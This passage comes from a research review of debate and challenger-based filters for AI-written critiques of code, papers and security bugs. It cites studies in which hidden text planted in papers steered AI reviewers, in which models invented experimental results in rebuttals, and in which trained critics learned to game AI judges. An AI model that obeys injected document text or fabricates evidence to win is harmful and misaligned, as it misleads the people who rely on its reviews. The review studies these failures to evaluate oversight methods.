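Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one and three rounds. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an additional reply partly made up for a weaker judge in an experiment that trained the debaters. Elasky and colleagues did no training and make no claim about whether replies help with training.

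The design may also explain the null result. The critic was free to agree, and neither side was trained to win arguments. Michael wrote that the method sounded like a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. An untrained proposer may be bad at exposing a false objection, in which case better replies could still help.

The advantage over consultancy might also come from a second model doing more work. To test this, the researchers gave the judge two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which was not significant. For the smaller pairing, it fell significantly, from 0.694 to 0.638. More text in defence of a program did not replace an independent check of it. The researchers call these experiments preliminary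 and did not run them on the puzzles.

### Faulty tests

Three months before this study, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from an earlier design. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and the judge did as well or better when it saw only the solutions. They attributed this to judges accepting plausible arguments when both debaters are wrong, and to debates containing more such arguments. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of the failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program.

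Some of these programs may have been correct. The researchers had models examine the tasks, using the debates as a guide, and this turned up at least one problem in each of 646 tasks. One task requires a program to produce a series covering every day between two dates, including both. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked them as failures.

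Faulty tests can also reward a critic for a mistaken objection. If the critic says that a correct program will fail, and a faulty test rejects the program, the benchmark credits the critic with finding a fault. Elasky and colleagues argue that this harms debate more than consultancy, because only debate gives someone a reason to point out the mismatch between program and test. They corrected the tasks but left BigCodeBench out of their main experiments, so we don't know how much of the 90% was due to bad tests and how much to gullible judges. Their main results on code also depend on tests, many of them written by models.

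### Mathematics

The later post adds three pairings on mathematics problems with a known final answer, between 721 and 745 problems for each:

| Debaters / judge | Solution only | With critic's first statement | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

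Debate scores higher than consultancy in every row, and the post counts the first two pairings as further successes. But consultancy is a poor baseline here, because the proposer's defence of its own solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. A judge who sees only the solution is a more relevant baseline for deciding whether to add an exchange to a filter. Against that baseline, debate raised the score by about five points for the larger Qwen pairing, made no difference for gpt-oss and lowered it by five for the smaller Qwen pairing.

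Grading against a known answer doesn't test the reasoning. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number but didn't prove the decisive step, that a certain sequence gives the maximum. The critic agreed without proving it either, and the benchmark counts this as a correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the original study for this reason and suggested grading the reasoning itself in future experiments.

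## What survives when AI systems review scientific papers?

Hidden tests can check whether a program works, but no test shows whether a paper overstates its results or should have tried more datasets. Some systems that filter critiques of papers therefore have a model play the paper's author and point out what a reviewer has missed or misread. Zou and colleagues built one such system, DIAGPaper, and also tested it without the author model.

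### How DIAGPaper filters critiques

One model first reads the paper and writes questions suited to it, such as whether the reported improvements are statistically significant. Each question goes to a separate advocate, a reviewer agent instructed to look for that one kind of weakness. The advocates record each critique with a category and its location in the paper.

The author agent is the challenger. It reads the whole paper and rates each critique on its validity (fully valid, partially valid or invalid) and on how strongly the paper's text supports it (substantial, moderate, or weak to absent). The two sides argue for at most three rounds. Instead of a separate judge, DIAGPaper uses a fixed rule that combines the two ratings into a score and discards the critique if the score is below 0.4 after three rounds. The score comes from the challenger's own ratings, so any bias the challenger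 has also biases the filter.

In one example, a reviewer agent objected that a paper on language models for antibodies had not tried other training objectives. The author agent replied that the paper justifies its choice and supports it with experiments, and that not trying everything is different from designing a study badly. The critique scored 0.32, so the rule removed it. Twelve reviewer agents had written 36 critiques of this paper, and 14 survived. Over all the test papers, an average of 40% survived. (Elsewhere Zou and colleagues put the share removed at roughly 40 to 60%.)

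Anyone rebuilding this filter would have to guess some of its rules. An exchange can end early if the author agent gives a "fully valid" response with substantial evidence that the reviewer cannot counter. But "fully valid" is also the highest rating for a critique, so this rule could mean either rejecting the critique or keeping it. Rejecting it makes more sense. An exchange also ends early if both sides agree that the critique is partially valid with moderate support, and the critique then presumably survives. Zou and colleagues do not explain how two three-level ratings produce a score like 0.32, which would be impossible if the levels were evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and the ratings were weighted equally.

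They set the threshold of 0.4 using a large collection of reviews and the revisions that followed, and treated a change to the paper as a sign that its authors had accepted the critique. But Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* that authors sometimes make concessions to satisfy a reviewer who is wrong. A threshold fitted to authors' edits may therefore let through unreasonable demands that are easy to meet.

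DIAGPaper then ranks the surviving critiques and shows the user only the most severe. Half of the ranking score depends on how often critiques of the same category appear in the summaries that conference organisers write, compared with individual reviews. The other half comes from the author agent's two ratings, so these ratings affect the output a second time.

### Overlap with human reviews

Zou and colleagues tested DIAGPaper on two collections of human reviews. AAAR covers 993 papers from several fields of AI. Du and colleagues' ReviewCritique covers 100 papers on language processing and labels individual sentences of the reviews. Only 15 of its 40 labellers had served as area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing at a conference, although Zou and colleagues describe the group as area chairs. An expert who had served as one settled the labellers' disagreements.

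The labellers marked a sentence as deficient if it contained a factual error or misread the paper, but also if it was unconstructive, too subjective or unsupported by evidence. A true complaint therefore counts as invalid if the reviewer gave no evidence for it. Zou and colleagues used 1,374 review segments as valid critiques and 364 as invalid ones.

They then measured how closely each system's critiques matched the human ones in meaning. The table gives F1 scores for this overlap, with the corrected score explained below:

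| System | AAAR | Valid critiques | Invalid critiques | Corrected score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGPaper | 51.9 | 50.2 | about 40 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.4 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 18.8 |
| MARG | 46.2 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 20.2 |
| Reviewer2 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 41.3 | 20.7 |
| AgentReview | 38.5 | 41.2 | 37.7 | 21.8 |

GPT-4o is a single general-purpose model here, and the other three are earlier review systems. MARG's precision, recall and F1 on AAAR are identical to GPT-4o's on the valid critiques, so one set is probably a copying error.

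DIAGPaper matched the human reviews best on AAAR and on the valid critiques. But this measure penalises correct critiques that no human made, and in Kim and colleagues' data, discussed earlier, 82% of the unmatched criticisms were correct.

Low overlap with the invalid critiques looks like a good result, but a model that writes nonsense also achieves it. Zou and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the precision and recall on the valid critiques:

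$$\widetilde{F1}_{\text{inv}} = \frac{F1_{\text{invalid}}}{P_{\text{valid}} \cdot R_{\text{valid}}}$$

DIAGPaper has the best corrected score, but nearly all of its lead comes from the denominator. The formula reproduces the other systems' published scores up to a constant factor, so we can work backwards from DIAGPaper's score to estimate its uncorrected overlap with the invalid critiques. The result is about 40, compared with 41 for GPT-4o. If DIAGPaper had GPT-4o's overlap, its corrected score would still have been 15.3. The score mostly repeats the finding that DIAGPaper resembles the valid critiques more, and is little evidence that it avoids the invalid ones.

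The result has some value, because DIAGPaper's overlap with valid critiques exceeds its overlap with invalid ones by about 10 points, compared with only 5 for GPT-4o. However, neither figure is a survival rate. One could measure survival rates by giving the author agent the 1,738 labelled human critiques and counting how many valid and invalid ones survive, but Zou and colleagues do not report such a test.

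### DIAGPaper without the author agent

The closest they come is an experiment that removed one part of the system at a time. Removing the author agent lowered F1 on the valid critiques the most, from 50.2 to 45.2, slightly below GPT-4o alone. Replacing the questions written for each paper with 20 fixed ones lowered F1 to 48.6, and removing the ranking lowered it to 48.5.

The author agent appears to do more than shorten the list of critiques. Removing critiques at random should reduce recall without raising precision, so F1 would fall. F1 rose with the author agent, which means the final critiques resembled the valid human ones more closely.

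But Zou and colleagues report the experiment only for valid critiques, so we don't know whether the author agent also reduced the overlap with invalid ones. A filter that favoured whatever reviewers commonly say would improve the published figure too, and might keep common mistakes along with common insights. The author agent removes critiques, causes reviewers to reword them and contributes half of the ranking score, and the experiment can't separate these three effects. It also doesn't show that the exchange of arguments matters, because it didn't test a version in which the author agent rated each critique once and nobody replied.

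A small human check comes closer to measuring validity. Three senior doctoral students examined 50 critiques from five systems, about ten per system on average, and decided by majority vote whether each identified a real problem. None of the critiques closely matched a human review. The students accepted 88.9% of DIAGPaper's critiques, 71.4% of GPT-4o's and 62.5% of MARG's. They also accepted 88.9% of those from Reviewer2, a single-agent system with no author to filter its critiques. DIAGPaper's critiques were much more specific to the paper, but the check is too small to show that filtering made them more often valid.

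Most of DIAGPaper's errors (71%) were demands that went beyond the paper's scope, such as much larger experiments or many additional comparisons. Out-of-scope demands were also the most common deficiency that Du and colleagues found in model-written reviews in 2024, making up 30% of deficient sentences. An author agent that checks critiques against the text has trouble removing these demands, because the paper does lack the experiment and whether it needed one is a matter of judgement. The exchange also caused some errors, with DIAGPaper sometimes attaching a refined critique to the wrong passage.

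*Tree-of-Concerns* compares its system with a simplified DIAGPaper, which used 20 fixed questions and had the author agent rate each critique once. On the paper's benchmark of unacknowledged limitations, 11.7% of the simplified version's critiques matched a known limitation, compared with 14.4% of those from a single prompt to one model. This is weak evidence about the full DIAGPaper, but it suggests that an author agent's rating is not enough by itself to produce precise critiques.

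The exchange in *Tree-of-Concerns* removes only 13.6% of critiques, while the one in DIAGPaper removes about 60%, although the challenger has the same role in both. Differences in instructions, candidate critiques and rules could all explain the gap, and rejection rates alone don't show which filter is better.

### What the paper alone cannot settle

Zou and colleagues define a valid critique as one that is well grounded in the paper's text and supported by specific evidence there. They do not ask whether the paper's scientific claims are true. The two standards give the same result for a critique such as "the paper reports no error bars", because reading the paper is enough to check it, but not for many others.

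Suppose a reviewer agent objects that the pneumonia paper ignores a more accurate detector published a year earlier. If no such detector exists, the critique is false, but the author agent has only the paper and can't check. The critique may even look correct because the paper doesn't mention the detector. The author agent may also reject a valid critique. If the reviewer agent correctly objects that another group published the same method first, the author agent may dismiss the objection by quoting the paper's claim that the method is new.

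Du and colleagues found no reference errors in the model-written reviews of 2024, because those reviews did not name specific works. A system that aims for specific critiques is more likely to make such errors. Zou and colleagues list the lack of a literature search among DIAGPaper's limitations. *ReviewerToo* (2025) describes an author agent that receives a summary of related work but answers all the reviews together instead of contesting each critique. Even a literature search at the time of review would not reveal every limitation. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, 42% of the known limitations that every system missed required knowledge of later research.

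### Can a model tell which critiques to contest?

An author agent is useful only if it objects to invalid critiques more often than to valid ones. Du and colleagues gave six models human reviews, along with the paper and the authors' replies, and asked them to pick out the deficient sentences in the reviews. The best model reached an F1 of 22%, and about five in six of the sentences it flagged were not deficient, so an author agent with that error rate would mostly object to valid critiques.

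Khatri and Patwardhan (2026) describe *Defend*, a tool that helps authors write rebuttals to their reviewers. They tested a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 185 segments from reviews of four ReviewCritique papers. The model first predicted whether each segment was deficient, scoring 0.54 for precision and 0.53 for both recall and F1. These figures are probably averages of the scores for deficient and sound segments, because the figures for the later steps must be averages. If so, guessing would score about 0.5.

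The model then wrote a reply to each segment, and another model checked whether the reply refuted the reviewer where the real authors had done so. The refutation score was 0.29 when the replies were based on the model's own predictions. It rose to 0.76 when Khatri and Patwardhan supplied the correct label, the type of error and the kind of reply needed. Adding related literature changed neither score. The model could often write a suitable refutation once it knew that the reviewer was wrong, but it was bad at recognizing when that was the case, and in a filter nobody tells the challenger which critiques are invalid. The study used only four papers and a model from 2024, so it suggests that models may do poorly as challengers but doesn't measure what current models can do.

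A challenger can also win by making things up. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) reports that models trained on peer-review texts often fabricate experimental results when they write rebuttals directly. If the author agent answers a valid critique with an invented experiment and nobody checks the quotation, the critique is wrongly discarded. Training can improve rebuttals, but the goal of the training matters. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes a model trained to write rebuttals, which people preferred to GPT-5 and Gemini. They may have preferred its rebuttals because they were convincing, so this doesn't show that the model contests the right critiques.

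*TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) provides better evidence that models can learn to recognise bad reviewing. The system judges whole reviews, not single critiques. Separate tools check a review's claims against the paper, classify the errors, look for constructive advice and flag bias or hostility. A small model trained on expert labels then decides whether the review is deficient. On 90 model-written reviews, 28 of them deficient, TADDLE reached an F1 of 0.82 and found about three quarters of the deficient ones. Four general-purpose models given a few examples scored between 0.47 and 0.59. Longformer, an older trained text classifier, scored 0.66, which was not statistically significantly different from TADDLE's score.

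The deciding model needed its training. When Duan and Li gave the same tool results to an untrained version, it called almost every review deficient, and accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. The untrained model had the evidence but no reliable way to decide how much of it should count against a review. DIAGPaper's author agent faces a similar problem whenever it has to choose between "partially valid" and "invalid".

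However, TADDLE's success depended only partly on checking facts. Removing the tool for bias and tone lowered F1 by 0.14, and removing the fact-checking tool lowered it by 0.08. Many of the reviews came from models instructed to write bad reviews, for instance by misreading trends in figures, so their defects may be more obvious than natural ones.

Switching off the literature search lowered F1 by 0.13, but something other than the loss of the retrieved papers probably caused part of the drop. The tools used the search only 0.04 to 0.05 times per review, or about four times in 90 reviews, while the fall in accuracy corresponds to about eight reviews. The result therefore supports giving an author agent access to other papers less strongly than the size of the drop suggests.

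### How many real errors reach the filter?

No exchange can recover an error that the reviewer agents never mention. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers find errors. They had a model insert contradictions into 257 conference papers, which produced 1,164 altered versions with one contradiction each. The researchers also mapped the claims and evidence in each paper as a network, and treated a contradiction as more severe the closer it was to a main claim.

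Teo and colleagues' own system, MLR, reads a paper in three passes before it writes a review. When it wrote four reviews of each paper, at least one caught the contradiction in over 70% of cases where it affected a main claim, about four times the rate of the next best system. Part of the gain came from the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, since a simpler system also improved considerably when they switched it to Claude.

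Real errors were much harder to find. Teo and colleagues also ran the systems on papers whose authors had withdrawn them and stated the reason:

| System | Named the same error as the authors | Raised at least a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| MLR | 16% | 26% |
| AI Reviewer | 9% | 14% |
| AgentReview | 6% | 18% |
| LLM-Review | 2% | 5% |

Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the systems were designed for machine learning. Some of the authors' explanations were also too vague to match with confidence. But the inserted contradictions were probably easier to notice, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly into the surrounding text. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so newer models may find more. At the rates in the table, even a perfect filter would leave more than 70% of the errors undiscovered, so a short list of surviving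 critiques would not show that a paper is sound.

AgentReview has agents that play the authors and reply to reviews, but it did not clearly do better than AI Reviewer, which has none. The benchmark doesn't count false critiques, though, which are what the replies are meant to remove. The only evidence on MLR's false critiques comes from researchers who submitted their own manuscripts. They agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they responded to (68%), compared with 92% of the strengths. Some of the 26 rejected weaknesses may have been valid, since authors have reasons to reject criticism of their work. MLR has no author agent, so we can't tell whether one would have removed those 26 weaknesses.

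Finally, a dishonest author can tamper with the text that all these systems read. Teo and colleagues inserted instructions for AI reviewers into 50 rejected papers as invisible text. These instructions strongly influenced all four systems' reviews, and MLR detected them in only 8 papers. An author agent reads the same file, so a dishonest author could also use hidden text to instruct it to reject every critique.

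## What survives when AI systems report software defects?

Many critiques of programs can be tested, whereas critiques of papers often depend on judgement. If a critique claims that a function crashes on an empty list, anyone can run the function on one and see. Refute-or-Promote, a defect-finding method Agarwal described in April 2026, combines an adversarial exchange with such tests. Agarwal used it for 31 days on seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ standard.

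### The stages of Refute-or-Promote

Each candidate critique passes through four stages:

1. One advocate argues that the defect is real, and two challengers argue that it isn't. The challengers see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning.
2. Two advocates and three challengers repeat the exercise. One challenger sees everything written so far, one sees only the claim, and the third, a more capable model, sees a selective summary.
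3. An agent runs the program to find out whether the defect occurs, and challengers reassess how severe it is.
4. A model from another family criticises the claim after reading a short summary and being told where in the code to start.

A critique survives the first stage only if its advocate makes a plausible case and neither challenger refutes it from the code. The two sides work in parallel and never answer each other. A coordinating model compares and judges their arguments, and a person reviews the final survivors and can overrule the model. Agarwal calls the test in the third stage mandatory, but a critique with strong arguments can still move on provisionally without a test result.

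The filter rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security critiques, or 79%. In the two later campaigns, on the colour-management library lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, it rejected 25 of 30. The later figure is more informative because Agarwal had by then settled the procedure, which the earlier campaigns had helped to shape.

The estimates for the separate stages are inconsistent. Agarwal estimates that the first stage rejected about 63% of the 171 candidates and the second about 42% of the rest, which leaves about 37. About 36 survived the whole process, so the last two stages together can have rejected only about one. Yet Agarwal credits the final critic alone with about five rejections. Agarwal alone assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and combined batches of candidates whose counts don't match from stage to stage, so the estimates don't show which stage did most of the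 filtering.

Nor does the rejection rate show whether the survivors are valid. The best evidence for that is what outsiders accepted. Agarwal lists four vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, and eight security fixes that projects adopted without one. If each of these twelve was a separate survivor, outsiders have confirmed about a third of the 36. The others may also be valid, and some were still under review. (Agarwal's headline total of "36+ outcomes" is a different set, since it includes more than 20 defects in technical standards and three compiler bugs.)

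The rejection rate also depends heavily on the candidates. In the C++ standard, a text that can't be run, Agarwal confirmed about 20 of 23 candidates, 19 of them editorial. Slips in a text are probably easier to recognise than security flaws, so the low rejection rate there doesn't mean the filter was weaker.

### A false flaw in OpenSSL and a real one in lcms2

Agarwal made the test compulsory after an error in the first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. That campaign used more than 80 agents. Ten reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, all endorsed a critique of the code that handles encrypted messages. According to the critique, the code responded differently to correctly and incorrectly formatted messages, and an attacker could learn secret information from the difference.

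A fresh model instance then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have seen no difference. The reviewers had all assumed that a correctly formatted message yields the right key. This is true of the original message, but an altered message sent by an attacker yields a wrong key even if its format is correct. A later check then fails, and the program responds just as it does to a badly formatted message.

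Agarwal sometimes writes that all 80 or more agents endorsed this flaw, although the detailed account mentions ten. Either way, the group included reviewers assigned to attack the claim, and they shared the mistaken assumption. A challenger could have found the error by reading the code, but the test exposed it without anyone having to suspect that assumption. Agarwal partly blames a habit from earlier work on the C++ standard, where reasoning about the text was the only method available.

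In lcms2, the reviewers made the opposite error. A critique claimed that a size calculation could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. In the fourth round the reviewers unanimously rejected the critique with the verdict "DO NOT FILE", because the smallest input known to cause the problem was 174 megabytes and they saw no realistic way for an attacker to deliver it. Another agent, told to look for other inputs, then found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-41254.

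Agarwal says in one passage that this agent rescued the critique, and in another that only a human override recovered it. Presumably a person reopened the case and gave the agent its task, because the procedure has no automatic step for reviving a rejected critique.

In the OpenSSL case, the reviewers were wrong about how the program behaves. In the lcms2 case, the stated reason for rejection was that the overflow seemed impractical to exploit, not that it couldn't happen. The dispute was about whether a real bug counted as a vulnerability, as with 36 of the findings that curl's team classified. The reviewers also treated their failure to find a smaller input as evidence that none existed. One small input disproved that claim, which no single test could have confirmed.

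Agarwal concludes that agreement among agents should not by itself raise confidence in a verdict. The two cases show that unanimous reviewers can be wrong in either direction, but Agarwal picked them because they were instructive, so they don't show how often this happens. (Why models share errors is the subject of a later section.)

Tests can also mislead. In the wolfSSL campaign, a program written to demonstrate a leak detected its own calculation and reported it as the library's. Agarwal then added a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour. A challenger must therefore be able to examine the test as well as the claim.

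The study has serious limits. One person with expertise in the field chose the targets, refined the prompts and decided when to overrule the models, and nobody has independently repeated the work. Agarwal didn't test the method with individual parts removed, so we don't know how much the challengers contributed beyond the tests. In one campaign, a critic from another model family found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family had approved, but this result concerns fixes, not critiques. Recall is also unmeasured, because nobody checked a sample of the 135 rejected critiques. At least one critique, in the lcms2 case, was wrongly rejected at first.

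### VulTrial

A benchmark of labelled programs lets researchers count both kinds of error. In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) tested a mock court called VulTrial on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair has a vulnerable function and a harmless one that shares at least 80% of its text.

In VulTrial, a "security researcher", the advocate, lists possible vulnerabilities in a function. A "code author", the challenger, either refutes each one or accepts it and proposes a remedy. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board judges whether each vulnerability is valid and how severe it is. VulTrial flags the function if the board finds at least one vulnerability valid, highly severe and in need of an immediate fix.

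Widyasari and colleagues mainly report how often a system classifies both functions in a pair correctly. With GPT-4o, VulTrial did so for 18.6% of pairs, about twice as many as a single model. However, tossing a coin for each function would get both right 25% of the time. Their figures also allow us to calculate how often each system flagged the two kinds of function:

| System (all with GPT-4o) | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Both right |
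|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 19.1% | 16.6% | 9.2% |
| GPTLens | 65.5% | 61.8% | 10.1% |
| VulTrial | 59.8% | 52.6% | 18.6% |
| VulTrial with a trained moderator | 57.5% | 47.1% | 22.1% |
| The same without the challenger | 78.2% | 73.6% | 14.5% |

GPTLens is an earlier system in which a critic scores the vulnerabilities that other agents suggest. In every row, only 51 to 55% of the flagged functions are vulnerable, compared with 50% for flagging at random. VulTrial flagged three times as many vulnerable functions as the single model, but also three times as many harmless ones.

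The last two rows show the challenger's effect. Adding it cut the flags on harmless functions by more than a third and those on vulnerable functions by about a quarter. Its objections were therefore only slightly more likely to remove a false flag than a correct one, and many of them overturned correct verdicts.

Making the challenger more or less ready to object mostly changed how many functions VulTrial flagged. Widyasari and colleagues trained the challenger on 50 pairs of functions, using answers it had written after being shown the correct labels. Before training, it accepted two vulnerabilities for every one it refuted. Afterwards, it refuted four for every one it accepted, and VulTrial flagged 21% of vulnerable functions and 16% of harmless ones. Additional rounds had the opposite effect. By the third round, the challenger accepted three vulnerabilities for every one it refuted, and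 the share of pairs in which VulTrial judged both functions correctly had fallen from 22.1% to 18.6%.

Widyasari and colleagues conclude that all four roles, including the moderator, are necessary. But the four figures published for VulTrial without a moderator are identical to those for a version with three trained roles, so one set is probably a copying error.

Each label covers a whole function, so flagging a vulnerable function counts as correct even if the board upheld a vulnerability that the function doesn't have. The share of valid critiques may therefore be lower than the table suggests. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models may distinguish the functions much better.

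### Alerts from static analysis

Programmers dealt with false alarms long before language models existed. Static-analysis tools search code for suspicious patterns without running it, and each alert is a critique. Agarwal considers filtering these alerts a different problem from filtering a model's own claims. An alert comes from a fixed rule, whereas a model that judges another model's claim may share the bias that produced it.

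Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, asked agents to decide whether alerts from static-analysis tools were real. One agent examined the code and gave the verdict, with no exchange between agents. The main test set, the OWASP Benchmark, contains 1,415 small Java programs with a planted vulnerability and 1,325 without one. At least one of four static-analysis tools raised an alert on 98.3% of the harmless programs. After the best agent, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, checked the alerts, 6.3% of the harmless programs still had an alert.

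The same agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. By the formula given earlier, a filter with these rates would raise the share of valid alerts from 5% to about 39%. Xiong and Zhang still advise against letting such an agent suppress alerts automatically.

The vulnerabilities the agent missed were mostly of a few kinds. It missed 77% of the cases of weak encryption and 85% of those of weak hashing, sometimes dismissing them as mere departures from good practice. It missed fewer than 3% of the cases where user input reached a system command or a database query, because it could follow the data through the code. Weak encryption was also a major source of the remaining false alarms. In the weak-encryption false alarms that Xiong and Zhang examined, the code also printed internal error details to the user, and agents upheld the alert because of that other problem. This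 supports the earlier suspicion that an invalid critique is harder to refute when the work contains some other fault.

Letting a model investigate further can leave more harmless programs flagged. DeepSeek Chat left 11.2% of them flagged when it answered from a single prompt and 13.1% when it worked through SWE-agent. Xiong and Zhang found 145 harmless programs that the single prompt had classified correctly and the agent had not. In these cases, the agent tended to start with the alert, then look for other possible problems, such as missing cookie settings, until it found a reason to call the program vulnerable. A challenger that has to answer one specific claim therefore needs to avoid searching for other defects.

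Xiong and Zhang then took 50 alerts from real Java projects. They counted two as real because these matched known fixes, and Xiong judged the other 48 by inspection, which gave 31 false alerts and 19 real ones in all. Five of the twelve combinations they tested show how widely the tradeoff varied. The last column is calculated from their published shares, and some runs failed, so each figure rests on fewer than 20 real alerts:

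| Model and agent software | False alerts removed | Real alerts removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 77% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 68% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 64% | 26% |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 39% | 0% |

The combination of agent and model that removed the most false alerts also removed two thirds of the real ones. SWE-agent with Claude was the best on the OWASP Benchmark, but OpenHands with Claude did better here, removing slightly more false alerts and fewer real ones.

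The most favourable result comes from 50 alerts in C and C++ projects, whose flaws were fixed after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. SWE-agent with Claude removed 21 of the 22 false alerts and only one of the 28 real ones. A single prompt removed eight false alerts, whether or not it included all the files the agent had consulted. The gain therefore came from investigating step by step and not just from having more code to read.

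But at least 12 of the 22 false alerts claimed that a variable was never used. Because such a claim says that something is absent, an agent can refute it by finding one place where the program uses the variable. A challenger usually has no such counterexample, so the result may not carry over to critiques that are harder to refute.

Benchmark results also need checking against the alerts that companies face. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) compares several kinds of filter on alerts from a company's own software, including prompts with examples of real and false alerts, models that help determine whether a program can ever follow the path an alert describes, and older classifiers trained without language models.

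### An auditor without a challenger

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a preprint published in November, measures what happens when nobody challenges the critiques. It tests CrossAudit, a system in which one developer's model audits work by another developer's model. CrossAudit flags a program if the auditor raises at least one objection it considers serious enough to block the program.

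The programs were short Python functions that had passed a set of visible tests. Dong counted them as defective if they failed a hidden set. The auditor read each program eight times and flagged it if any reading produced a blocking objection. It flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Combining 20 readings from three models raised these rates to 48.2% and 36.0%.

About 11% of the programs that passed the visible tests were defective. At that base rate, only about 18% of the programs flagged after eight readings would be defective, and about 14% of those flagged by the three models together. More readings found more defects but made each flag less reliable.

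Even a flag on a defective program may give the wrong reason. In one reading whose text Dong kept, the auditor objected to 9 of the 110 defective programs, and only five to seven of these objections described the actual failure. Some of the missed defects may be due to flaws in the benchmark. The auditor and two other models all failed to flag 57 defective programs, and two model raters judged that the written task for 44 of them didn't determine the answer the hidden test expected.

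Dong also tried to turn objections to correct programs into tests. In a new set of readings, the auditor flagged 20 of 150 correct programs. Another model extracted specific inputs from the objections, and Dong ran the programs on them. Two programs gave a different answer from the reference solution, nine gave the same answer on every input, and the objections to the other nine contained no usable input. So a critique may not be precise enough to test, even when the program can be run.

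The wording of the task can greatly affect false alarms. In a further experiment on scientific code, each program was one step in solving a larger problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, partly because one step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step as the task and gave the whole problem only at the end, as context, it flagged 36.0%. The share of defective programs it flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

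An automatic check can detect only the faults it was built to find. Dong prepared reports of numerical results and inserted errors into some of them. A program that compared the reports with their source files found all 49 errors that made the files disagree, but none of the 25 false results that appeared consistently in every file. The auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by redoing the calculation. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be correct. Eight of those flags identified real mistakes that Dong had made in preparing the reports, but scoring them against the original labels would have counted them as false alarms.

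### Failing tests as witnesses

Even a failing test can appear to confirm an invalid defect report. If the model that wrote the test got the expected result wrong, the test will fail on a correct program.

Dong examined whether agreement between models can remove wrong tests. When a program failed a generated test, a model independently generated more sets of tests, and the filter kept the failure if the program also failed enough of those sets. Dong counted a test as wrong if the benchmark's own solution also failed it. Wrong tests produced 12.2% of the failures that a majority of the new sets confirmed, and 14.9% when one confirming set was enough. Dong had set a limit of 2% in advance. Comparing the tests within the original set gave 12.8%, so generating more tests brought no clear benefit.

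Dong cites somewhat similar figures from two other systems that filter generated tests by agreement. In Taherkhani and colleagues' system, 84 to 91% of the tests that passed the filter were valid. In Xu and colleagues' system, the expected results were correct in 89 to 93% of cases. These percentages count individual tests, whereas Dong counts failures of a test on a program, so they aren't directly comparable. But all three studies suggest that roughly one in ten model-written tests is still wrong after filtering. A judge in an exchange should therefore let the challenger dispute the expected result, for instance by citing the sentence in the specification that contradicts it.

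Claude, an AI agent, designed, ran and wrote up Dong's studies under Dong's direction, and models made every rating that required judgement. The main rates of flags on defective and correct code rely less on model judgement because they depend on running the hidden tests, but the explanations for why the auditor missed a defect depend on the models' opinions.

### Anthropic's figure for Code Review

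Commercial systems can report much lower error rates because they measure errors differently. Anthropic reports that users of Code Review, its tool for reviewing changes to software, mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. A wrong finding that nobody marks does not raise this figure. If 20% of the findings were wrong and users marked one in 25 of those, the figure would be 0.8%.

We don't know how many wrong findings go unmarked, but the data behind *CodeReviewBench* showed that developers often don't respond to a bot's review at all. Users may also not notice that a finding is wrong, especially if it recommends a harmless change. To estimate precision, Anthropic would have to check a random sample of all findings, including unmarked ones.

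## When does the more persuasive side win although it is wrong?

Many critiques can't be tested, so the judge has to decide by the arguments, and the side that argues better may win even if it is wrong. A persuasive advocate can get an invalid critique accepted, and a persuasive challenger can get a valid one rejected. A filter can be prone to one of these errors but not the other, so each needs its own evidence. Experiments that train models to debate mainly provide evidence about the first error, while experiments on how models react to contradiction provide evidence about the second.

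### A critic trained to win

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned high rewards. If another model sets the rewards, the first model may learn judge hacking instead of the task. The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests whether a critic can prevent this. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

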